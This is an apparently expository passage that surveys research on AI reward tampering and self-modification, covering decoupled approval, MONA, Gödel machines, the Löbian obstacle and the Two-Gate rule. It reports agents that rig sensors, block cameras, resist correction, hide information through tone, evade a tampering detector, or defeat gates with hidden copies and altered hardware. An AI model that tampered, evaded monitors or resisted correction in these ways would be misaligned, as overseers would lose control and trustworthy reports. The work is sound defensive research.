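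The chip industry's history gives some support to both sides. According to Omohundro, Intel began formally verifying its hardware after a division error in its Pentium processor cost it $475 million. But in 2024, researchers disclosed a security flaw that affected AMD processors going back to 2006. Omohundro cites that flaw as a reason for more verification, but it also shows how long a weakness can remain in widely used hardware before anyone reports it.

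Two proponents, Tegmark and Omohundro, include this gap in their list of unsolved problems. They call for secure manufacturing, chips that are easier to inspect, and limits on the error that arises when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. In 2013, Omohundro wrote that people can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory.

Duplication can reduce such errors. The Univac I, an early computer, had two arithmetic units that did every calculation separately so that it could compare the results. If each unit made an error once in a million calculations, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong together only once in a trillion. This estimate applies to accidents. A system trying to cause an error would look for conditions that affected both units at once, so the errors would no longer be independent.

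The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that verification only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the formal model matches reality. He would rather ask what could go wrong and how likely it is. For a hardware lock, the two approaches overlap, since designers need a list of possible failures to decide what their model should include.

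The amount of inspection needed depends on what people want to guarantee. If someone had altered 1 per cent of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. If only one chip had been altered, their chance of finding it would be 0.3 per cent. Random inspection could therefore help to enforce a limit on an AI's total computing power, but it would be a poor way to protect the one chip that calculates its reward.

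## Can an agent be designed to have no reason to tamper with its reward?

Researchers have designed agents that provably gain nothing from certain kinds of tampering. Each proof assumes something about what the agent can change, and access to hardware can break several of these assumptions. Removing the motive to tamper avoids relying on barriers such as isolating or encrypting the system that produces the reward, which Everitt and colleagues doubted in 2021 would keep working as agents became more capable.

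### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence of what people want. The agent does not know the true utility function. A person or program applies that function to the state of the world and sends the result to the agent as a reward. If the agent has tampered with its sensors, it may receive a different number.

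The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B describes what the agent expects to happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, which includes the condition of the agent's own sensors, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent then observes reward r. C describes what the agent thinks people want. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and from this the agent can calculate C(r | s), the probability that the true function gives state s the value r.

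Learning from reward does not remove the motive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter show that, without a further constraint, their agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. It would arrange to receive evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. They therefore allow an action only if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

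Their main theorem states that the value of any allowed action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over all states and utility functions. The observed reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent cannot make an action more valuable by falsifying the reward. It can still learn from the reward once it arrives, but it cannot choose an action because it expects the reward to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

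In the paper's example, a chess agent assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The table compares two of the agent's options.

| | Reach a neutral position honestly | Lose and rig the sensor to report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward it expects to observe (B) | 0 for certain | 1 for certain |
| Reward it thinks the state deserves (C) | 0 for certain | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 |
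| Value without the constraint | 0 | 1 |
| Does the constraint allow it? | Yes | No |

Without the constraint, the agent would lose on purpose. A reward of 1 after a loss would make sense only if losing were good, so the agent would come to believe that it was. With the constraint, it could still lose honestly, but the expected value of that is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

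The designers need a C that agrees with B whenever the sensors are intact, but they do not have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering. Two such states were enough in their toy model, which had 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. In that model, an ordinary reinforcement learner always tampered with its reward, while the constrained agent usually had only non-tampering actions to choose from. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

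This agent has no reason to avoid learning, because it judges actions by the beliefs it will hold after seeing the reward. People could therefore correct its view of what they want by giving it different rewards. It is an open question whether the agent would also let them switch it off or redesign it.

The constraint would cover a rigged sensor chip as well as rigged software, provided the agent foresaw the effect. If the warehouse robot knew that a new chip would inflate its count, it could not install the chip. If it did not foresee the fault, B would not reflect it, and the constraint would allow the chip. The robot's processor also has to compare B with C. The theorem does not cover a robot that rewires that processor, since Everitt and Hutter leave changes to the agent itself to the companion paper that contains Theorem 16.

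### Planning by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues offer separate remedies for tampering with the reward function (the warehouse robot's counting program, for example) and for tampering with that function's input.

Designers can protect the reward function by making the agent score every predicted future with its current function, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for his Gödel machine. Let Sₜ be the state at step t, and Θₜ the reward function installed at that step. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it gains by installing a function that gives higher rewards. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where k is the present step, so later edits to the function don't affect how it scores those states.

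Such an agent can be realistic or ignorant in the sense used earlier. An ignorant agent's lack of foresight is useful when people want to correct the agent. The realistic robot that counted every carton resisted its designers' update because it valued the update at 5.4 and keeping its old function at 9. An ignorant robot would value accepting the update at 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9, so it would give up nothing to block it. It would also give up nothing to receive the update, and might unplug the update cable if the cable got in its way.

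Another approach is to let the agent learn its reward function in a way its own actions cannot bias. A direct learner tries to maximise the reward function people intend, and treats what they say or do as evidence about it. A counterfactual learner works out which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function.

Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for either object between −1 and +1. The table gives the best policy for each design, worked out in theory.

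| Agent | What it does | Its attitude to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects both objects | Avoids or reverses a correction if that pays more |
| Realistic, with present reward function | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | Resists |
| Ignorant, with present reward function | Passes the user, ignores the tiles and collects diamonds | Indifferent |
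| Direct learner | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds | Seeks correction, but ignores updates that it considers uninformative |
| Counterfactual learner | Predicts that the user would choose diamonds, and collects them | May ignore an update that people would not have made under the harmless policy |

A direct learner might go too far in seeking correction and forcefully interrogate people to find out what they want. It might also dismiss a valid correction if its designers had wrongly described how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs, so that the agent learns its reward function but is ignorant of changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could switch it off and set the function themselves.

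These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, an assumption that shared hardware can break. Suppose the counting program takes up half of the robot's processor time. Replacing it with a single line that returns 1 would let the robot plan faster and shelve more boxes, which its present reward function rewards. An ignorant robot would then have a reason to overwrite the program, whereas a realistic robot would foresee the harm and refuse. Running the counting program on a separate processor would remove the ignorant robot's reason to overwrite it.

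### Tampering with the input

A robot that plans by its present reward function might still cover its camera with a photograph of boxes, because its present counting program would count those boxes too. One remedy, which builds on Hibbard's work, is to calculate the reward from the robot's beliefs about the shelf, which taping up a photograph would not change.

The beliefs must then keep the same meaning over time. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90 per cent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), but a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses those numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour. A realistic agent might therefore resist having its model retrained, whereas an ignorant one would not. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they are spread across a neural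 network.

Alternatively, the reward function could score the agent's whole history, as Dewey proposed. If some fixed policy performs the task reliably, a suitable function must exist, because it could reward the agent for following that policy. But designers who already knew the policy could program it directly.

A reward based on beliefs would still work if the robot knowingly rewired its camera, since the robot would know that the images were false. The reward could fail if a faulty memory module altered the stored beliefs, because the reward function would have no other data to compare them with.

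### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a simpler remedy on neural networks. At each step, a supervisor scores an action for its long-term merit, and the agent is trained to maximise only that immediate score. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

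Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent asked for a score on the action it took, tampering would score 10 and working 1, so training would favour tampering. With decoupling, tampering occurs in half of the steps, whichever action the agent asks about. It therefore adds 5 to both average scores, giving 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working still scores 1 more.

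The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action raises only the scores for questions about that same action.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in the distance between two movable blocks. The agent collects apples and can corrupt its feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

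| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reinforcement learning through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The two approval rows are for policy-gradient training. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate but earned about 7 per cent less true reward. Much of the benefit came from short-sightedness alone. The agents without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but did not go looking for one.

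The detector's failure suggests that relying on detection is risky. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, the detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and human supervisors would make more mistakes than the network. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and humans could not score that many actions.

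This experiment comes closer to hardware tampering than any other test of these remedies, because the agent could physically move the parts that stored its feedback. The method should still work if an AI altered a chip so that every score came out 10 points too high. It would fail if the altered chip always returned the same number, because the scores would no longer show which action was better. The agent would have no incentive to make that change, but might make it by accident.

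### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related method for language models that might carry out plans their supervisors do not understand. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it only according to

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that judgement without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the present reward, including by misleading the overseer.

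In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. All the models had the same reward signals, and the researchers repeated each method ten times.

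In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey the nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

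A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not be why the model hid the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would therefore earn 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 30 steps would earn 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's judgements less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

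The cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. The trained model learned to influence the frozen copy through its tone.

An agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it helped to win the game. They do not recommend the method for current systems. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

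Whether MONA removes an agent's reason to tamper with its hardware depends largely on how soon the change raises the agent's reward. Ordering a chip or replacing a memory module raises it only later, so MONA gives the agent no reason to do either unless the overseer approves. But a single command that overwrote the reward register before the current step's score was recorded would raise the reward immediately, so designers would still have to lock that register.

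### Five remedies and their weaknesses

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to stop an advanced agent from intervening in its reward: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. They have concerns about all five.

Decoupled approval and MONA both rely on myopia, or short-sightedness. The main weakness of this approach is that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted model. Language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also cheat over several steps because of a character its developers gave it. Such a model could plan a hardware change even though its training never rewarded one.

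A perfect imitation learner would tamper only as often as the people it copies. If it copied engineers, it would presumably modify hardware, because engineers do. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that an imperfect imitation could still be unsafe. The way demonstrations reach the learner also matters. In REALab, imitators did well when the demonstrations arrived securely and much worse when they passed through the movable blocks, although Uesato and colleagues attribute this mostly to the design of the blocks.

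A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, chooses at random from the best fraction of the actions a person might take. If it chooses from the best tenth, it is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any particular action. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of rigging a reward circuit, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 100,000 per decision, but over 100,000 independent decisions this could add up to 63 per cent. Choosing from a smaller fraction would improve its results but weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only while the hardware makes the random choice correctly.

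A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst prediction it considers plausible. In Cohen's thought experiment with the magic box, the agent might expect honest work to earn 0.6 whether the box or the camera sets its reward. Holding a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera would earn 1 if the camera sets the reward, but perhaps 0 if the box does, so a risk-averse agent would keep working. If it learned that the camera sets the reward, its caution would no longer prevent tampering. Caution would also discourage unfamiliar hardware changes, including useful repairs.

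Inverse reinforcement learning infers a utility function from people's behaviour. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent could alter its observations so that people seem to want something easier to achieve. The warehouse robot might edit its recordings of staff so that the staff seemed to want empty shelves. The usual models of how people act on their wishes do not account for forged recordings, so the robot might treat them as real evidence. Everitt and Hutter expect that designers could adapt their constraint to this method. Without that constraint, the robot would need a camera and memory that it could not alter.

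## Can it be proved that a restriction survives self-modification?

Designers can prove that a restriction will survive an AI's changes to itself, but every such proof rests on assumptions that hardware self-modification could make false. Proof matters because a design that removes an agent's reason to tamper stops working once the agent replaces that design. Some researchers study when a program can prove that its own rewrite is an improvement. Others have more recently studied when a program can show this from test results instead.

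### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proofs with tests.

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One does the task, and could be the warehouse robot's learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The machine's utility is usually the total undiscounted reward it expects from now until the end of its life.

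The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- what the designers know about the environment
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text
- the initial contents of memory, including the program itself
- the utility function

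A rewrite then takes four steps.

1. The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and build a proof about it.
2. Every line of the proof must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record what some part of memory currently contains. This prevents the searcher from inserting a false step, provided that the axioms are true.
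3. The machine checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This theorem states that switching to the new program at a given time has higher expected utility than keeping the present one.
4. If that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except for a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

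While the machine keeps its present program, it continues to search for a better one, so it does not simply adopt the first improvement it finds. Suppose the robot has a million steps left and earns 0.6 a step. Deleting the proof searcher would free enough processor time to raise this to 0.7, for a total of 700,000. But suppose the searcher will find a rewrite worth 0.8 a step after another 100,000 steps. Waiting is worth 60,000 + 720,000 = 780,000, and the machine cannot prove the target theorem for deleting the searcher. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative.

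Finding these proofs could take an impractically long time. The initial search gives longer proof techniques a smaller share of its time. If a technique has ten instructions, each drawn from a set of 16, the search takes about a trillion (16¹⁰) times as long as running that technique alone. The machine could speed up its search, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove. This failure is fairly safe for a restriction, because a machine that finds no proof stays as it is.

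### What the proof protects

Schmidhuber considers whether the machine might install a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards. The machine could not do so, because it would first have to prove that the change was useful according to its present utility function. It therefore resists such changes for the same reason a realistic agent does.

Designers could use this to preserve a restriction. Suppose the robot can earn a reward of at most 1 per step for its remaining million steps, and its utility function subtracts 2 million if it ever alters its evaluator. No rewrite that led it to alter the evaluator could earn enough reward to offset the penalty, so the robot could not prove such a rewrite useful, as long as its axioms were true. The restriction would survive even though the code containing it was not locked.

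The proof requirement protects a bad utility function as well as a good one, so the machine would resist correction, as the realistic robot that counted every carton did. It might also wirehead, like any realistic agent that maximises reward, because utility in Schmidhuber's standard formula is the sum of the rewards the machine receives as input. He mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

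### When the hardware no longer matches the axioms

In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the instruction pointer, the number that identifies the processor's next instruction, increases by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. In another example, he assumes that only external inputs can change two particular bits of memory, and the total reward rises by 3 whenever both bits are 1.

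If the robot replaces a part with one that fits the same axioms, its earlier proofs remain correct. But a faster processor can invalidate them even if every instruction works as before. Schmidhuber gives a sample theorem that a certain input will very probably arrive within 15,597 cycles. On a processor ten times as fast, the same wait could last about 156,000 cycles. The hardware axioms would still be true, but the axioms that connect the machine's cycles to events in the world would need revision.

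A part that breaks a hardware axiom causes a more serious problem. Suppose the robot adds the network card from the earlier example, which can write directly to memory. The card sets both reward bits to 1 when no external input has arrived. The searcher can deduce from the old axioms that the bits are still 0, but it can also read the memory and record that they are 1. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the searcher could prove the target theorem for any rewrite, including one that removed the restriction. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem does not cover this case because it assumes consistent axioms.

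He suggests a version for unreliable hardware in which the axioms assign probabilities to what the machine will do. An unexpected reading would then be improbable instead of contradictory, so it would no longer make everything provable. But if the axioms still described the old hardware, the machine would calculate its expected utility from the wrong probabilities.

The machine might also change its hardware on purpose. Schmidhuber sees no reason why it should not, and imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends the first ten years building a faster computer. If it received no reward in those ten years, its reward per year would have to rise by more than 11 per cent afterwards to make up for the loss. To prove that its reward would rise this much, the machine needs axioms from which it can predict how the new computer will behave.

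Schmidhuber does not work out what should happen to the hardware axioms after such a change. In his formal model, a fixed rule determines how memory changes from one cycle to the next. New equipment can be part of the environment in this model, but a machine that replaced its own processor would have to replace that rule. The new program would need new hardware axioms, and the old axioms could justify them only if they already described the new processor accurately. If a fault or an outsider changed the hardware, nothing would prompt the machine to update its axioms, and it would go on producing logically valid proofs about its old hardware.

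*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes this criticism further. An agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that its memory is reliable. The book concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations, and that only proofs in pure mathematics escape the problem. Their conclusions are indeed no more reliable, but a formal proof lists its assumptions, so engineers can check which hardware axioms a new part would break before they install it.

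### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect hardware axioms, an agent that relies on proof has difficulty approving a successor, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose the warehouse robot takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It cannot examine every action the successor might take, so it looks for a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true.

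A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Suppose that, for some statement φ, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T then also proves φ. The general guarantee would cover every φ, including "0 = 1", so a system that proved the guarantee would also prove that 0 equals 1. Therefore, no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If T proves ψ, then φ is true."

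1. Suppose T proves ψ. T can then also prove that it proves ψ. Putting the two together, it proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it establishes that if T proves ψ, then T proves φ.
3. The guarantee adds that if T proves φ, then φ is true. So if T proves ψ, φ is true.
4. This conclusion is ψ itself, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can confirm that it has proved ψ, and φ follows from step 3.

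These steps work for any statement φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the result to three rules. Axiom K lets an agent combine things it has proved. Axiom 4 lets it prove that it has proved something, and the rule of necessitation lets it treat any theorem of the logic as something it has proved. Many standard models of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science include all three.

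If the successor handed over its whole argument for adding a processor, the robot could still check that proof line by line. The trouble comes from approving all the successor's proofs in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own code faces the same problem. It tries to establish that it will reason correctly afterwards, but it cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

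Schmidhuber argues that when a Gödel machine proves the target theorem, the proof automatically covers all later rewrites that depend on the current one. His theorem applies once the machine has found such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle affects which proofs it can find. A rewrite that only improves the robot's grip may raise no difficulty. But the value of a new proof searcher depends partly on whether its future proofs will be correct, which the machine cannot establish in general.

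There are several ways round the obstacle, and each gives something up.

The simplest approach is to let each successor use a weaker formal system than its predecessor. A robot could reason in a system that assumes the next system down is sound, and so on for, say, five levels. Each robot could then trust the one it built, but each could prove less than the one before, and the fifth could not approve a successor.

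Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But by Löb's theorem, an agent in such a sequence cannot prove that its own system is sound.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. The three rules and self-referring sentences together produce Löb's theorem, so any logic that avoids the theorem must weaken one of the rules or exclude such sentences. Without axiom 4, for example, an agent might prove that a plan was safe but be unable to prove that it had proved this. That would make it harder for the agent to reason about its own future decisions.

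Designers could also limit which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, as *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions. The machine could not then improve the protected parts.

Suppose a fixed routine blocks every attempt to write to a robot's reward cell, whatever the robot's planner concludes. The robot can prove that a successor with the same routine will never write to that cell. This proof needs only the successor's code and accurate hardware axioms, so the robot doesn't have to trust any of the successor's proofs. But if the successor may replace the routine whenever it proves that a replacement is safe, the robot again has to trust the successor's proofs.

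### Five things a learner can change

Most current AI systems learn from data and do not prove anything about their own changes. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines what can be guaranteed for such systems. It divides self-modification into five types, called axes.

| Axis | What changes | Example in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the learner updates itself | It takes larger steps when adjusting its weights |
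| Representational | Which prediction rules it can express | It adds new features for recognising boxes |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | It adds a module that checks plans |
| Substrate | The machine model and memory it runs on | It moves to another processor |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | It starts to require a larger gain before accepting a change |

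In the theory, these changes matter through their effect on the set of prediction rules the learner could end up using. New features can enlarge this set, and a new architecture can enlarge it indirectly. A different update method changes only how the learner searches the set. A stricter approval procedure can make the set smaller.

Wang and colleagues measure the size of such a set by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set contains a rule to match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. In their example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree when that improves its utility. A degree of d gives a VC dimension of d + 1. With 20 training examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on those examples would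 be no evidence of how well the learner will do on new ones.

Their main theorem is that a self-modifying learner has a guarantee exactly when the union of all the rule sets it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some number of examples, the same for every source of data, is enough to find a nearly optimal rule with high probability.

Limiting each set separately is not enough. A set with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can move freely among all such sets can reach any rule.

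A system that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee but does not necessarily fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict far better than worst-case theory suggests. Their proof that a learner will grow past every limit applies only if its utility includes a bonus for greater capacity and it can always find a change that adds some. Without such a bonus, a learner might cross the boundary, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

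### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that a learner stay on the safe side of the boundary by accepting only changes that pass two gates. The learner's risk is its average error on new data, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates this risk on validation data, which it has not used for training.

- The validation gate requires that measured risk fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in a measurement and τ is a safety margin.
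- The capacity gate requires that the new rules all belong to a set that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension no larger than a cap K.

The rule counts ε twice because the old and new measurements could each be off by up to ε. Suppose the old risk measures 0.30, ε is 0.01 and τ is 0.02. The new risk must then measure 0.26 or less. The true old risk is at least 0.29 and the true new risk is at most 0.27, so the real improvement is at least 0.02.

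This limits how many changes the learner can ever accept. If R₀ is its true risk at the start and R* is the lowest risk that any rule in the fixed set can achieve, the number of accepted changes is at most

(R₀ − R*)/τ

If risk starts at 0.30 and cannot fall below 0.10, a margin of 0.02 allows at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 changes. The learner could propose thousands more, but the gates would reject them. People reviewing every change that passed both gates would therefore have at most ten to examine.

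The guarantee requires a large amount of validation data. The measurement error ε shrinks roughly as √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the error bound fails. The theory leaves a constant factor unspecified. If that factor is 1, K is 50 and δ is 5 per cent, reducing ε to 0.01 requires about 530,000 examples, and halving it again requires four times as many. The learner can use the same examples for every change, provided that nobody used them to choose the cap, the margin or the permitted set of rules.

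The guarantee also assumes that the validation data are independent samples from an unchanging source. This assumption is hard to meet when a robot's actions affect what it later sees, and reward tampering could break it completely. If the robot could replace the validation images with easy ones, its measured risk would fall and a useless change could pass the first gate. The rule therefore needs a protected evaluator, which it does not provide.

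### What the theory says about new hardware

Wang and colleagues prove three results about changes of substrate, which alter only the machine that carries out the learner's specification, not the specification itself.

The first concerns Church–Turing equivalent machines, each of which can compute everything the other can, given enough time and memory. Moving between such machines does not affect whether a problem is learnable, and it changes the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. This is because the new machine can simulate the old one and so produce the same prediction rule from the same data, though perhaps at a different speed.

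The second result is that moving to a machine with a fixed amount of lasting memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable. The example is finding an unknown whole number k from examples labelled according to whether they are at least k. This problem is learnable because its VC dimension is only 1. But a learner with 8 bits of lasting memory has just 256 possible states, so at least two of any 257 values of k must leave it in the same state, and it cannot give the right answers for both. Every real computer has limited memory, so in practice the result is a warning about machines whose memory is too small for the task.

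The third result covers hypothetical machines that could compute more than any ordinary computer. Such machines would affect learnability only if they enlarged the set of rules the learner could reach. In that case, the VC dimension of the enlarged set would determine whether the guarantee still held.

These results concern only whether a system can still learn from data. They do not show that its goals stay the same, that its reward remains accurate or that people can still turn it off. Suppose the warehouse robot moves to an equivalent processor on which its planning program can write to the reward cell. The first result implies that the robot can still learn as well as before, and it might learn how to raise its own total.

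The Two-Gate rule would also be an unsuitable test for hardware upgrades. If a faster processor left all the robot's predictions unchanged, the robot's measured risk would not fall, so the validation gate would reject the upgrade no matter how safe it was.

### Gate integrity

The Two-Gate guarantee holds only if the gates stay in place, a condition Wang and colleagues call gate integrity. An agent could gain by weakening a gate that blocked changes it considered useful. For example, it might raise the capacity cap from 50 to 5,000 and then make a change the old cap would have blocked. A second gate could control changes to the first, but the agent might edit the second gate too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit. They do not claim to have fully solved the problem.

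Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying system must also remain "teachable", meaning people can still change its behaviour by correcting it. A gate would then have to reject changes that made the system too unresponsive to correction, even if they improved its performance. One way to test teachability is to give a modified system a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes on related cases.

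Their experiments offer only weak support. A small learner that kept optimising beyond a set limit was almost as accurate as one that stopped (91.5 against 91.7 per cent). The same corrections then improved its accuracy on new cases by 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the learner that stopped. The reported spread around each gain was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a toy example.

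The table compares the three ways of protecting a gate.

| Protection | Who can change the gate | Main cost | How a hardware change could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | Nobody | Mistakes and outdated tests remain | The agent moves to a machine that does not run the gate |
| Outside enforcement | People or a separate system | Each change needs time and evidence | The agent runs a copy that the reviewers do not know about |
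| Recursive checks | The agent, if the new gate keeps the old limit | Every new gate needs its own proof or test | An altered processor reports a failed check as passed |

A fixed gate is the simplest kind to reason about. Lenat's protected meta-level in Eurisko was an early example. But if the designers choose the wrong cap or poor validation data, a gate that nobody can change will keep enforcing the mistake.

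If the check on self-modification is enforced from outside the system, people can correct it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of working AI agents. A user has to approve each new version before MOSS deploys it, and MOSS can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. Restoring the old version undoes a bad change to the code, but it would not stop a copy already running on another machine.

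The same paper shows how much evidence an outside check may need. It covers agents that rewrite their harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Cai and colleagues also call their rule "Two-Gate", but its first gate requires enough improvement on tasks the agent used to fail, and its second limits how much scores change on tasks the agent used to complete. Suppose the agent fails 30 per cent of its tasks and the second gate allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, which lowers the overall average score by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The improvement on failed tasks must therefore raise the overall average by more than 0.035 plus an allowance for measurement error.

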